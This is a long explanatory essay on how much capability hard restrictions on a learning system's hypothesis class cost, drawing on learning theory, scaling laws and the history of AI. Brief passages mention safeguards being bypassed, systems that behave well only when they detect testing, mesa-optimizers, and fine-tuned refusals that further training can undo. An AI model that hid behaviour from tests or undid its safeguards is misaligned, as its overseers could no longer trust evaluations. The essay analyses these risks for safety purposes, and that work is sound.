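# The capability cost of hard restrictions on what a learning system can represent

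## What does it mean to restrict what a learning system can represent?

A learning system is a program that gets its rule from data. Engineers choose a general form for the rule, with adjustable numbers called parameters, and a training procedure sets those numbers so that the rule fits a body of examples. A neural network is a rule of this sort, made of layers of simple arithmetic units, and the language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks with billions of parameters. Each setting of the parameters gives one function from inputs to outputs, and there are functions that no setting gives. Restricting what a system can represent means deliberately ruling out some functions before training starts, usually to make certain that the trained system will not have a particular property. The worry is that the restriction will rule out useful functions along with the dangerous ones.

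### The basic terms

The *hypothesis class* is the set of all functions a learning system could end up with, whatever data it sees. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) defines it similarly, as everything a learning algorithm may output across all possible training samples. For a system that acts, such as a robot controller, the equivalent is the *policy class*, the set of all rules for choosing actions that the system could end up following.

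Training picks one member of the class by lowering the *training loss*, which measures how badly the current function does on the examples. For a system that outputs probabilities, the usual loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the system gave to the correct answer. The value of −log p is about 0.01 when p is 99 percent and about 4.6 when p is 1 percent, so a confident wrong answer raises the loss far more than a confident right one.

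Many functions in a class typically fit the examples about equally well, so the system needs some other basis for choosing among them. *Inductive bias* is anything in a system's design that makes it favour some functions over others before it sees data. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, illustrates it by fitting polynomial curves to points. One way to keep the curve simple is to allow only terms up to the second power. Another is to allow powers up to the fifteenth but penalise higher powers more heavily. On points that lie along a straight line, both methods give something close to a straight line. On points with a complicated pattern, the quadratic fits poorly however many points there are, while the fifteenth-order curve can follow them despite the penalty. The textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) points out that whether a given bias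 helps depends on the function being learned.

A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that predicts a model's error from its size, its data or its training compute (the number of arithmetic operations spent on training). A common form is L = E + A·C^(−α), where L is the error, or loss, C is the compute, A is a constant, and E is a floor set by unpredictability in the data. The *scaling exponent* α determines how fast the loss above that floor shrinks as compute grows. These exponents are small. With α = 0.05, ten times the compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 11 percent.

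### Hard restrictions and soft ones

A *hard restriction* is a limit built into the system so that training cannot reach anything outside it. Most classifiers, for example, end with a softmax, which turns the network's outputs into positive numbers that sum to one. *Hybrid Modeling Design Patterns* (2024) observes that because this step is part of the architecture, no prediction can violate that rule, during training or afterwards.

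Most safety measures in use are softer than this. A penalty, for example, adds a term to the training loss for each violation. *Imposing Hard Constraints on Deep Networks* (2017) describes the result as a compromise between fitting the data and satisfying the constraint. The system can still represent every forbidden function, and the penalty only raises the loss for those functions.

Fine-tuning, further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples, also leaves the class unchanged. Developers use it to make language models refuse harmful requests. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied its effects inside small networks whose abilities they had either written in by hand or trained on artificial grammars. Fine-tuned networks often seemed to have lost an ability, but it was usually still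 there beneath a thin "wrapper" that fine-tuning had added. Pruning a few weights or training for a few more steps on a relevant task restored the ability. These were toy systems (plus some models trained on children's stories), so the results don't establish how thin the wrapper is in a frontier model. However thin it is, fine-tuning moves a model from one member of its class to another, and more training can move it back.

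An output filter is harder to classify. It blocks or changes a model's outputs without restricting what the model itself can represent. If the filter were exact and nobody could remove it, the model and filter together would have a hard limit on their outputs. But real filters are often learned classifiers that make errors, and anyone who has the model's weights can run the model without the filter.

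*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) tested several of these options on one task, steering a simulated vehicle past two obstacles while minimizing control effort and distance from the goal state.

| Controller | Cost | Maximum safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| Network, no restriction | 422 | 157.6 |
| Network, penalty for violations | 480 | 6.9 |
| Network, hard limit | 519 | 0 |
| Hand-designed controller, corrected at each step | 948 | 0 |

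The hard limit led to a control cost 23 percent higher than with no restriction, and 8 percent higher than with a penalty that left some violations in place. The last row, the closest here to a filter, is a controller designed without regard to the obstacles, with the smallest correction added at each moment to keep it safe. It was safe, but its control cost was nearly twice that of the hard-limited network, which trained with the limit in place and so could learn a good route within it. This is one small task with fully known physics, so the size of the gap shouldn't carry over to anything else.

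One reason to restrict what a learning system can represent is to get assurance that testing cannot provide. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain. Its example is ChatGPT, which OpenAI evaluated for months and whose safeguards users got around within a day of release. The paper also raises the possibility that a system could detect the test environment and behave well only there. It proposes proving that a system meets a written safety specification, relative to a mathematical model of the world. Restricting the class of models a system can learn is a cruder way to get some of the same assurance. If every model in the class has a property, the trained system will have it whatever training does, so nobody has to look for exceptions.

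*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) discusses "mesa-optimizers", learned algorithms that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, which may differ from the one their developers trained for. It gives the example of a system that learns a separate answer for every input, as in a lookup table. Such a system can never be a mesa-optimizer, because it does no searching. The larger the set of algorithms that training can reach, the more likely it is to contain a mesa-optimizer that training will find. The lookup table also illustrates the loss of capability, since it has no answer for any input that wasn't in its training data.

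One reason for caution about hard restrictions, apart from their cost, is that the guarantee covers only what the engineers actually implemented. Convolutional networks, a standard design for images, are designed so that shifting the input should shift the output to match. This is an instance of *equivariance*, the guarantee that transforming the input transforms the output in the matching way. In practice, sampling artefacts break the constraint, and Wilson cites a finding that vision transformers, which have no such constraint, can be more equivariant to shifts after training than convolutional networks are.

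Wilson argues more broadly that hard restrictions are unnecessary and "arguably undesirable", because a soft preference does about as well where the assumption is right and much better where it is only roughly right. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), on language learning, similarly holds that in large networks the hard limits of the hypothesis space matter less for inductive bias than the soft constraints inside it. This is plausible as advice about accuracy, but Wilson values soft biases because they rule nothing out, and the whole purpose of a safety restriction is to rule something out. We generally can't count on a hard limit adopted for safety to improve performance, so its guarantee has to be valuable enough to justify any lost capability.

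### Limits on function, form and action

A limit on the *function* constrains the relation between input and output, but not how the system computes it. Equivariance is one such limit. Another is a *Lipschitz bound*, which caps how much the output can change for a given change in the input.

A limit on *form* constrains the internal computation. A *concept bottleneck*, for instance, is a layer that makes a prediction pass through variables with human-readable labels. Two networks can compute the same function while only one of them is readable, so Dziugaite and colleagues treat the class as a set of representations instead of a set of functions. They also borrow a textbook example in which requiring a readable form makes learning infeasible, even though a rule of that form fits the data perfectly. The rules in this example have three clauses joined by "or", and each clause is an "and" of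 simple conditions, such as (fever and cough) or (fever and rash) or (exposed and not vaccinated). Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, finding a low-error rule of this form is intractable as the number n of variables grows. Multiplying out the brackets turns the same rule into one long "and" of three-way "or"s, drawn from (2n)^3 possible three-way "or"s, which is 8,000 for ten variables. A learner allowed to answer in this long form can find a good rule in reasonable time, though it needs more examples.

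A limit on *action* restricts what an agent may do but not what it computes internally. Min and Azizan implemented such a limit as a final layer that moves any forbidden output to the edge of the permitted region. If the rule requires the first output to be at least as large as the second, and the network computes 3 and 5, the layer returns 4 and 4. They prove that if the networks can approximate every continuous function without this layer, then with it they can approximate every continuous function that obeys the rules, provided that the rules can all be satisfied at once and none is redundant. So a hard limit need not remove anything except what it forbids, in which case the loss of capability depends on how valuable the forbidden actions were.

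Removing material from the training data differs from restricting what a model can represent, though developers often do both for similar reasons. A language model trained without virology papers belongs to the same hypothesis class as one trained with them. It lacks only the information, which later training or a document that a user pastes in can supply.

### The smallest example

Exclusive-or takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and gives 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. In this example, the four possible input pairs are equally likely.

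A learner restricted to linear classifiers cannot represent XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. A linear classifier computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and outputs 1 if the score is positive, so the boundary between its two outputs is a straight line. To get (1,0) and (0,1) right, w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, and adding them gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. To get (0,0) and (1,1) right, b and w₁ + w₂ + b must both be zero or less, and adding those gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, which contradicts the first result. The score x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 gets every case right except (1,1), so the best linear classifier is wrong on one case in four, and more examples of the same four cases will not improve it. In learning theory, this error of the best classifier in the class is called the *approximation error*, while the error that comes from choosing a classifier using limited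 data is called the *estimation error*.

Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published this result in 1969 as part of a study of single-layer networks. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) stresses that adding units to the single layer does not remove the limit. In *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem*, Seilkhan and Taizhanov (2026) reran the test with noise, scattering 100 points around each of the four corners. A linear model with three parameters correctly classified 76 percent of the training points and 71 percent of the test points, or 300 of the 400 points overall. Increasing the number of points per corner from 25 to 500 barely changed its score. A network with one hidden layer and 17 parameters classified every point correctly.

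### Three ways to measure the cost

The simplest measure is the *accuracy gap*, which is the difference between the two systems' scores when both are trained on the same data with the same compute. For exclusive-or, the gap is 25 percentage points. Gaps are hard to interpret because closing them by a single point may take few extra resources or a great many.

A *compute multiplier* measures the gap as how many times as much compute the restricted system needs to match the unrestricted one. It is a natural unit for the "safety tax", the extra resources a safe system needs compared with an unsafe one of equal capability. Sometimes the multiplier doesn't exist, because no amount of compute would let the restricted system catch up. A linear classifier, for example, can't get past 75 percent accuracy on exclusive-or. In general, if a restriction raises the floor of the loss curve, the multiplier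 goes to infinity as the target loss approaches the new floor.

Short of that, a restriction does the most harm when it changes the *scaling exponent*, because the multiplier then grows with scale. Suppose reducible loss falls as C^(−0.06) without the restriction and as C^(−0.05) with it, with the same constant in front. To match an unrestricted system trained with compute C, the restricted one needs compute C′ such that C′^0.05 = C^0.06. That gives C′ = C^1.2, so the multiplier C′/C is C^0.2. When C rises a million-fold, the multiplier rises by a factor of 10^1.2, or about 16.

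The growth factor is the same even if the constants differ, so a restriction that doubled the compute needed in a pilot study would multiply it by about 32 at a million times the scale. This increase would be hard to predict from the losses, because at equal compute their ratio is C^0.01 in this example and grows by only 15 percent over the same million-fold range.

Exponents can differ this much between real architectures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that carries forward everything it has read in a fixed-size memory. That memory is a structural limit of the relevant sort, though nobody adopted it for safety. The fitted exponents were 0.093 for the transformers and 0.067 for the LSTMs, which implies a compute multiplier that grows roughly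 as C^0.39. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. At 2017 compute levels, the estimated multiplier is about 77.

Other restrictions may not behave like this. Gundlach and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which changes of architecture or training method barely affected the exponent, and when they removed four later improvements from their own transformer, its exponent moved only from 0.093 to 0.089. Their models were also tiny, at under 30 million parameters, and long extrapolations from small exponents are fragile. They estimate that the advances they studied together give a 3,360-fold efficiency gain at 2023 compute. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, with the fit held fixed at the small end of their range, the estimated gain would be 485-fold or about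 36,000-fold, respectively.

Measurements of this third sort are scarce. Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, notes that studies of built-in symmetry usually report an accuracy gap at a fixed amount of data, or an efficiency ratio at one operating point, and rarely estimate a slope. Adly estimated one on a synthetic task, measuring how fast the saving in data grows with the size of the symmetry. The estimate was 1.28, against a theoretical prediction of 1, but the more conservative of its two error ranges ran from −0.63 to 1.72, which is too wide to show whether the saving grows at all.

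## What does learning theory say a restriction costs?

Few studies have measured how the capability lost to a restriction changes with scale, but learning theory can at least explain where the loss comes from. Ruling out functions can remove the best one and never adds a better one. It can also make a good function easier to identify from limited data, or harder to find in limited computing time. Compared with an unrestricted system, a restricted one can therefore be less accurate, equally accurate or more accurate.

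### Approximation error and estimation error

Some researchers report that interpretable models are less accurate than opaque ones, and others report no loss of accuracy. Dziugaite and colleagues set out to explain how both could be right. They left interpretability undefined and assumed only that certain members of a class H are marked as interpretable. They then compared a learner that searches all of H with one that searches only the marked subset, H_I. The basic argument doesn't depend on what the mark means, so it applies equally well to a subset marked as safe.

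The learner in this analysis picks the classifier in its class that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. A classifier's *risk* is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source. The risk of the learner's chosen classifier is the approximation error (the risk of the best classifier in the class) plus the estimation error.

A restriction can never lower the approximation error. Suppose the best classifier in H mislabels 5 percent of cases. Every classifier in H_I is also in H, so the best one in H_I mislabels at least 5 percent, and exactly 5 percent if H_I contains the best classifier in H.

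Estimation error can go down, for the following reason. Let G be the largest difference, over all classifiers in a class, between training error (the error rate on the training examples) and risk. The learner picks the classifier with the lowest training error, so its pick has a training error no higher than that of the best classifier in the class. The pick's risk is at most G above its training error, and the best classifier's training error is at most G above its risk. The estimation error is therefore at most 2G. If G is 2 percentage points and the best classifier has a risk of 5 percent, the learner's pick has a risk of at most 9 percent.

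The largest difference within a subset cannot exceed the largest difference within the whole class, so G is no larger for H_I than for H. The restriction can therefore lower the upper bound on estimation error, but this doesn't guarantee a lower error, because the unrestricted learner's error may already have been far below its bound.

Theorists bound G using the *VC dimension*, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class *shatters* a set of points if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, some member of the class gets all the labels right. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight-line classifiers in the plane can shatter three points at the corners of a triangle but cannot shatter any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. On the corners of a square, for example, no straight line gets the exclusive-or labelling right. H shatters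 every set that H_I shatters, so a restriction cannot raise the VC dimension. With m training examples, and with probability at least 1 − δ, G is at most a constant times √((VC dimension + log(1/δ))/m).

### How the amount of data decides the outcome

When there are far more examples than the VC dimension of H, both learners have an estimation error close to zero, so only the gap in approximation error remains. The restriction then adds almost no error if H_I contains a function about as good as the best in H, and otherwise it adds the whole gap. When examples are scarcer, the restricted learner may have a much lower estimation error, which can partly offset the gap or even outweigh it. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relationship between accuracy and interpretability can arise, so the conflicting reports can all be correct.

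An illustrative calculation shows the crossover. It treats the upper bounds as exact, drops their constants and writes estimation error as √(capacity/m), where capacity is a number like the VC dimension. In this example, the unrestricted class has a capacity of 10,000 and contains a perfect function, while the restricted class has a capacity of 100 and an approximation error of 0.03.

| Training examples (m) | Unrestricted risk, 100/√m | Restricted risk, 0.03 + 10/√m |
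|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 31.6% | 6.2% |
| 1 million | 10.0% | 4.0% |
| 9 million | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 100 million | 1.0% | 3.1% |
| 1 billion | 0.3% | 3.0% |

The restriction lowers the error rate when there are fewer than 9 million examples and raises it when there are more. At a billion examples, the restriction leads to nearly ten times as many errors, although the difference in percentage points is almost the same as at 100 million. A pilot study with a million examples would have found that the restriction more than halved the error rate.

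In general, the crossover comes at m = ((√C − √C_I)/g)², where C and C_I are the two capacities and g is the approximation gap. Halving the gap quadruples the amount of data at which the restriction starts to hurt. So if the bounds are a fair guide, a restriction that removes almost nothing useful could keep helping with any practical amount of data.

This example already gives a reason to doubt them. When a class contains a nearly perfect function, estimation error can shrink in proportion to capacity/m, which is much faster than shrinking in proportion to its square root. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a restriction may lose this faster rate by removing the nearly perfect function. If the unrestricted risk in the example is 10,000/m, the crossover drops from 9 million examples to about 190,000.

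The analysis also requires that the choice of H_I not depend on the training examples. A developer who trains many models and approves those whose workings look acceptable is making a choice that depends on those examples, so the bounds don't cover that procedure. They also don't cover a system if its data change after deployment. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, lists such shifts among the things classical generalization theory leaves out.

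### Do modern networks need the help?

Neural networks mostly avoid the estimation error that their capacity allows, whereas the calculation assumed that the unrestricted learner suffers it in full. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) starts from the well-known puzzle that a network with more parameters than training examples can memorise completely random labels, yet the same training procedure usually generalises on real data. A network that can fit any labels on its training set shatters that set, so the VC bound gives no useful limit on its risk. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that this doesn't make VC theory wrong. A finite VC dimension is exactly the condition for learning to succeed whatever the source of the data. But real data does not come from the worst possible source, and the function found by training is not a random choice among those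 that fit.

In Litman and Guo's explanation, training reduces a network's error in some directions (combinations of changes to its predictions on the training examples) and leaves it unchanged in others. They prove that the error in those other directions has no effect on any test prediction. In the directions where training does reduce error, a real pattern pushes the network the same way in batch after batch, so its effect grows in proportion to training time. The random part of each batch's push accumulates only with the square root of training time. So the network learns the pattern faster than the noise, even though it could represent both.

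Wilson argues that older theory already explains the puzzle if the bound depends on the function learned rather than the size of the class. In one such bound, for errors counted as 0 or 1, risk exceeds training error by at most √((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/2m), where P(h) is a weight given to the function h before seeing the data and is higher for functions with short descriptions. If a model trained on a million examples compresses to 10,000 bits, its risk is at most about 6 percentage points above its training error, however many other functions its class contains. Wilson cites a similar bound for a network with millions of parameters, which guarantees with at least 95 percent probability an error rate below 16.6 percent on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. He also cites evidence that larger networks are more compressible after training than smaller ones, so a larger class can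 have a tighter bound.

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their bound multiplies each layer's width by the number of directions in which its inputs vary, then adds the results across the trained network. A very wide layer therefore contributes little if its inputs vary in only a few directions. In experiments on images, this measure of complexity fell as the networks got larger. However, computing the bound from the training data alone requires a condition that Li and Xu leave as an open problem.

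This weakens the case for using restriction to improve accuracy. If the unrestricted class of 10,000 in the example has an effective capacity of 400, the crossover drops from 9 million examples to about 110,000. If its effective capacity is 100, the restricted class never does better. The approximation gap of 0.03 stays the same in each case, because even a better way of choosing functions can't select one that the class excludes.

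*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) shows both sides of this. It trained language models of different sizes on the same 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words), going through the text several times. Under a standard recipe, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. A smaller network is roughly a hard restriction of a larger one, so here a restriction helped, as the classical analysis allows. The researchers then tuned the learning rate, the number of passes and the *weight decay*, a penalty that pulls parameters towards zero. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value. After tuning, loss fell steadily as models grew, from about 3.78 at 150 million parameters to 3.47 at 1.4 billion on the fitted curve. The smaller model had therefore done better only because the larger one was poorly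 tuned, and a soft penalty removed that advantage without limiting what the larger model could represent.

Language models usually train on so much text that overfitting is a minor concern. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, note that when a model sees its text only once or a few times, the difference between its training and test loss is tiny compared with the rest of its loss. They derive a bound on this difference for models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and evaluate it on Pythia, a family of open models. The bound gets tighter as the models grow, because the loss varies less from token to token and rounding the parameters degrades the model less. But the bound is still loose, since with typical values it allows a difference of 1.8 nats per token, when the training loss is about 2 and random guessing would give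 a loss of about 11.

Estimation error can still be large when training and test loss are close. A model trained once on each text may not have fitted the text closely, so both losses can be well above what the best function in its class would achieve. The scaling law that Finzi and colleagues use includes a term for limited data that shrinks as D^(−0.37), where D is the number of tokens. Ten times the data cuts this term by only 57 percent, so a restriction that supplies correct knowledge in advance can still help.

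A restriction's effect on learning depends more on which functions it removes than on how many. In Adly's small experiments, networks with the correct symmetry built in needed less data, while networks with an equally large but wrong symmetry did worse than networks with none. Safety restrictions usually aren't chosen to fit the task, and modern theory gives little reason to expect that making the class of functions smaller will by itself make up for the capability they remove.

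### How quickly approximation error falls with size

The approximation gap was fixed in the crossover example, but developers can often reduce it by making the restricted system bigger. The size needed depends on the restriction. A 1993 theorem by the statistician Andrew Barron gives one of the clearest examples.

Barron considered networks with a single layer of n adjustable units, each computing a smooth step of a weighted sum of the inputs. To measure how rapidly a target function f oscillates, he used C_f, the integral of |ω|·|f̂(ω)| over all frequencies ω, where f̂ is the Fourier transform of f. If C_f is finite, then for every n some network of this kind has a mean squared error of at most (2rC_f)²/n over a ball of radius r. Doubling the number of units halves this bound, regardless of the number of inputs.

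He then considered a restricted system, in which the n units are fixed in advance and training adjusts only the weights for adding them up. A scoring system built from an approved list of features has this form. Whatever features are on the list, some function with the same limit on C_f leaves a squared error of at least the order of n^(−2/d). With 20 inputs that is n^(−0.1), so halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as many features. Cutting it by a factor of ten takes ten billion times as many features, compared with ten times as many units in the adjustable network.

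This restriction changes an exponent, which is the most harmful kind of restriction when a system scales. But the theorem is about the worst function in a large family, and someone who knows the task may be able to choose a short list of features that works very well. The 1/n rate is also weaker than it looks, because C_f can grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Barron proved that a good network exists, but training may not find it. The theorem also doesn't cover restrictions that leave the units adjustable, such as a requirement that each unit have a readable meaning.

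### A correct answer that training cannot find

So far the restricted system has been worse only when its class lacked a good function. It can also be worse when the class contains a perfect one. The three-clause rules in the textbook example from Dziugaite and colleagues show how. The technical name for their form is *three-term disjunctive normal form* (three-term DNF), and one of them, for flagging a patient, is

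(fever and cough) or (fever and rash) or (exposed and not vaccinated).

Suppose some rule of this form classifies every patient correctly, and the learner has to find a rule of the same form with a low error rate.

Learning these rules takes few examples, so data is not the obstacle. With n yes-or-no variables, each variable can appear in a clause, appear negated or be absent, so there are 3^n possible clauses and at most 3^(3n) three-clause rules. By a standard bound for finite classes, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε examples are enough for an error rate of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, where |H| is the number of rules. For 10 variables, a 10 percent error rate and 95 percent confidence, that comes to about 360 examples.

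The obstacle is the search. The learner has to sort the positive examples into three groups so that a single "and" covers each group without covering any negative example, and nothing in the data identifies the groups. This is as hard as a famous problem about graphs, which are points with lines joining some of them: can three colours be enough if no line may join two points of the same colour? To turn a colouring problem into a learning problem:

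1. Create one variable for each point.
2. For each point, write a positive example in which that point's variable is 0 and all the others are 1.
3. For each line, write a negative example in which the variables at its two ends are 0 and all the others are 1.

A three-term rule fits all these examples exactly when three colours are enough, with each clause covering the points of one colour. So a fast learner for three-term rules would also be a fast solver for three-colouring. Computer scientists widely believe that no such solver exists, even if it may use random choices. (In the notation of complexity theory, the belief is that RP ≠ NP.)

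Now let the learner answer in the longer form, an "and" of three-way "or"s. Multiplying out the patient rule gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 statements, one for each way of picking a condition from every clause. Four of them are redundant, which leaves

(fever or exposed) and (fever or not vaccinated) and (cough or rash or exposed) and (cough or rash or not vaccinated).

A learner can find a rule of this kind by elimination. With ten variables, it starts with all 8,000 three-way "or" statements, joined by "and". For each positive example, it crosses out every statement that is false of that example. For instance, a vaccinated patient with a fever and a cough but no rash or exposure is a positive case, so the learner crosses out "rash or exposed or not vaccinated". It never crosses out a statement in the true rule, because those statements hold for every positive case. The remaining rule is therefore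 at least as strict as the true one, so its only errors are rejections of positive cases, and these become rare as examples accumulate. The learner makes at most 8,000 checks per positive example.

The same finite-class bound shows that about 55,000 examples are enough for the longer form, compared with 360 for the short one. The result is also harder to read, because the learner may still have a great many statements that no example has ruled out.

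Both classes contain the correct rule, so both have zero approximation error, and the restricted class has the better bound on estimation error. Its only disadvantage is *optimisation error*, the difference between the best fit to the training data in the class and the best fit the learner can find in the time it has. Learning the long form and then translating it doesn't avoid this problem, because a fast method that always turned the long list into an accurate three-term rule would, together with the elimination step, be a fast learner for three-term rules. A developer who hopes to train an unrestricted model and then extract a readable one from it could face the same problem.

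The hardness result describes worst-case data sets as the number of variables grows, so it doesn't predict failure on any particular task. But it means a developer can't argue that a restriction on form reduces capability only slightly merely because a good function of that form exists.

### A correct answer that needs a huge network

Sometimes a restricted model can represent the right function only if it is impractically large. The best-studied examples are *monotone* networks, in which every weight is zero or positive, so the output can never fall when an input rises. This guarantee is useful for a model of house prices, for example, which should never value a house lower for being larger.

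The effect of the restriction depends heavily on the type of unit. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) shows that restricted networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for a weighted sum z, cannot closely approximate some monotone functions at any size. A ReLU is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Combining ReLUs with positive weights keeps the whole network convex, but the square root function is monotone and not convex. Suppose a network is within c of √x at 0, 1/4 and 1. By convexity, its value at 1/4 is at most three quarters of its value at 0 plus one quarter of its value at 1, which is at most 1/4 + c. Its value at 1/4 must also be at least 1/2 − c, since √(1/4) = 1/2. Both can hold only if c is at least 1/8, so every such network, whatever its size, is off by at least 1/8 at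 one of these three points.

*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (2025) reports that monotone ReLU networks of any depth cannot even approximate the maximum of their inputs, although that function is both monotone and convex. The usual ReLU construction computes max(x, y) as x + max(0, y − x), which needs a negative weight, and monotone networks don't allow those. A single *maxout* unit, which outputs the larger of two weighted sums, can compute max(x, y) with no negative weights. So whether a restriction on weights rules out a function can depend on the type of unit the network uses.

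Threshold units, which output 1 if a weighted sum reaches some level and 0 otherwise, are a middle case. Mikulincer and Reichman prove that four layers of them, with positive weights, can approximate every continuous monotone function as closely as one likes. So with enough units, the restriction excludes only what it was meant to exclude. But their construction uses (d + 2)(L√d/ε)^d units for d inputs, error ε and a function of steepness at most L. With 10 inputs, a steepness of 1 and an error of 0.1, that is about 10^16 units. A better construction might use fewer, but not for every function. They prove that for one monotone function, any monotone network with an error below 1/2 needs exponentially many units, at least e^(d^α) for some positive α, while ordinary threshold networks can approximate it with a number polynomial in d. They built this function from one in the theory of logic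 circuits, where researchers had already shown that circuits without negation can need exponentially more gates.

Hertrich and Loho (2024), in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations*, found similar growth for a practical problem. Maximum-weight matching is the task of pairing up n points so that the total value of the pairs is as large as possible. A fast algorithm has existed since 1965, but monotone maxout networks need a number of units exponential in n to compute the best total. So do input-convex networks, which allow negative weights only on connections directly from the inputs. The proof converts the network into a system of linear inequalities, two for each unit, and applies an earlier theorem that no small system of this sort can describe the matching problem. Even an approximate answer, guaranteed to be between the true value and 1 + ε times that value, requires a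 network of size exponential in n or 1/ε, whichever is smaller.

This theorem alone does not show that the restriction causes the large size, since nobody knows whether ordinary networks can solve matching at a reasonable size either. *Two Linear Programs are Better than One* (Black, Hertrich and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that ordinary networks can solve. Take an even number n of points, with a value on every possible line between two of them. The task is to choose lines with the largest total value, so that at least one connected group contains an odd number of points. The best total equals the sum of all the positive values minus the smallest cut that splits the points into two odd-sized groups, where the size of a cut is the sum of the positive values on the lines it crosses. An ordinary network can compute the smallest cut between each pair of points, sort the results and combine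 them, using on the order of n^8 units. The function is monotone and convex, so monotone and input-convex maxout networks can both represent it, but by Hertrich and Loho's theorem they need exponentially many units.

Exponential growth doesn't always matter at realistic sizes. If the hidden constants were all 1, 2^n would not overtake n^8 until n reached 44, and by then each network would need more than ten trillion units. The n^8 comes from this particular construction, and a better one may exist. The theorem rules out any general guarantee that a reasonable number of extra units will make up for a restriction on form.

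These networks cannot subtract. Hertrich and Loho prove that every maxout network computes the difference of two monotone networks, each the same size as the original. Adding one subtraction at the output would therefore restore everything the restriction took away, but it would also remove the guarantee of monotonicity, because the difference between two increasing functions can decrease. Before the new example existed, Hertrich and Loho suggested that input-convex networks might be a poor way to enforce convexity if ordinary networks turned out not to need exponential size. The alternative is to train an ordinary network and check it for the property afterwards, but Mikulincer and Reichman note that certifying a trained network as monotone is also difficult.

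## Where did hand-built structure lose to general learning?

Theorems about the worst function in a large class don't show how often restrictions reduce performance on real tasks. The history of AI gives some evidence. For decades, researchers built their own understanding of a task into their systems, and more general methods of search and learning later overtook many of those systems. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) used this history to argue generally against building in what researchers know. If the argument is sound, it seems to count against restrictions adopted for safety too.

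### Sutton's argument

Rich Sutton works on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions. His argument has four steps:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project.
2. Researchers often build knowledge into their systems, and this always helps in the short term.
3. In the long run, such systems plateau, and the built-in knowledge even obstructs further progress.
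4. Breakthroughs eventually come from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery and leave out even simple ways of thinking about space, objects or symmetries.

The argument depends mostly on the third step, which contains two claims, that built-in knowledge leads to a plateau and that it obstructs further progress. Learning theory predicts a plateau when built-in knowledge raises the approximation error. The claim about obstruction is largely about researchers. Time they spend on one approach isn't available for the other, and they become committed to the approach they know. Sutton also gives one reason that concerns the systems themselves, that built-in knowledge tends to complicate a method and make it less able to use extra computation.

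Whether an example bears on hard restrictions depends on why the hand-built system lost. A system that can't represent a good solution will plateau no matter how much computation it gets. A system with hand-made features (quantities that a person chose to calculate from the raw input) has the same problem only if it bases its decisions on those features alone. Sometimes a system loses because its rival made better use of computation, which isn't evidence about restrictions.

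### Chess and Go

A traditional chess program searches ahead through possible moves and replies, and scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Sutton presents this as a victory for massive search over programs built around human understanding of the game.

Michael Nielsen, in notes on the essay, objects that Deep Blue contained a great deal of human understanding. It examined about 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it scored them using roughly 8,000 features, many of which came from expert knowledge of chess. For example, a rook whose path was blocked by a pawn got about half the credit for a clear path if that pawn might capture an enemy pawn. Deep Blue's designers thought this feature was critical in the second game of the match. The 1997 result is therefore mostly about how to use computation,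 since programs on both sides of the argument could choose any legal move and the winner had many hand-made features.

AlphaZero (2017), from Google DeepMind, is a cleaner example because it had no hand-made features. It started with the rules and learned chess, Go and shogi by playing against itself. According to Sutton, Go researchers had put enormous effort into using human knowledge to reduce search, and this effort proved "irrelevant, or worse" once search worked at scale. The losing Go programs therefore differed from the winners both in their features and in how they used computation. AlphaZero did keep one hard restriction on its policy class, choosing only among legal moves. This didn't weaken its play, because an illegal move can't win a game.

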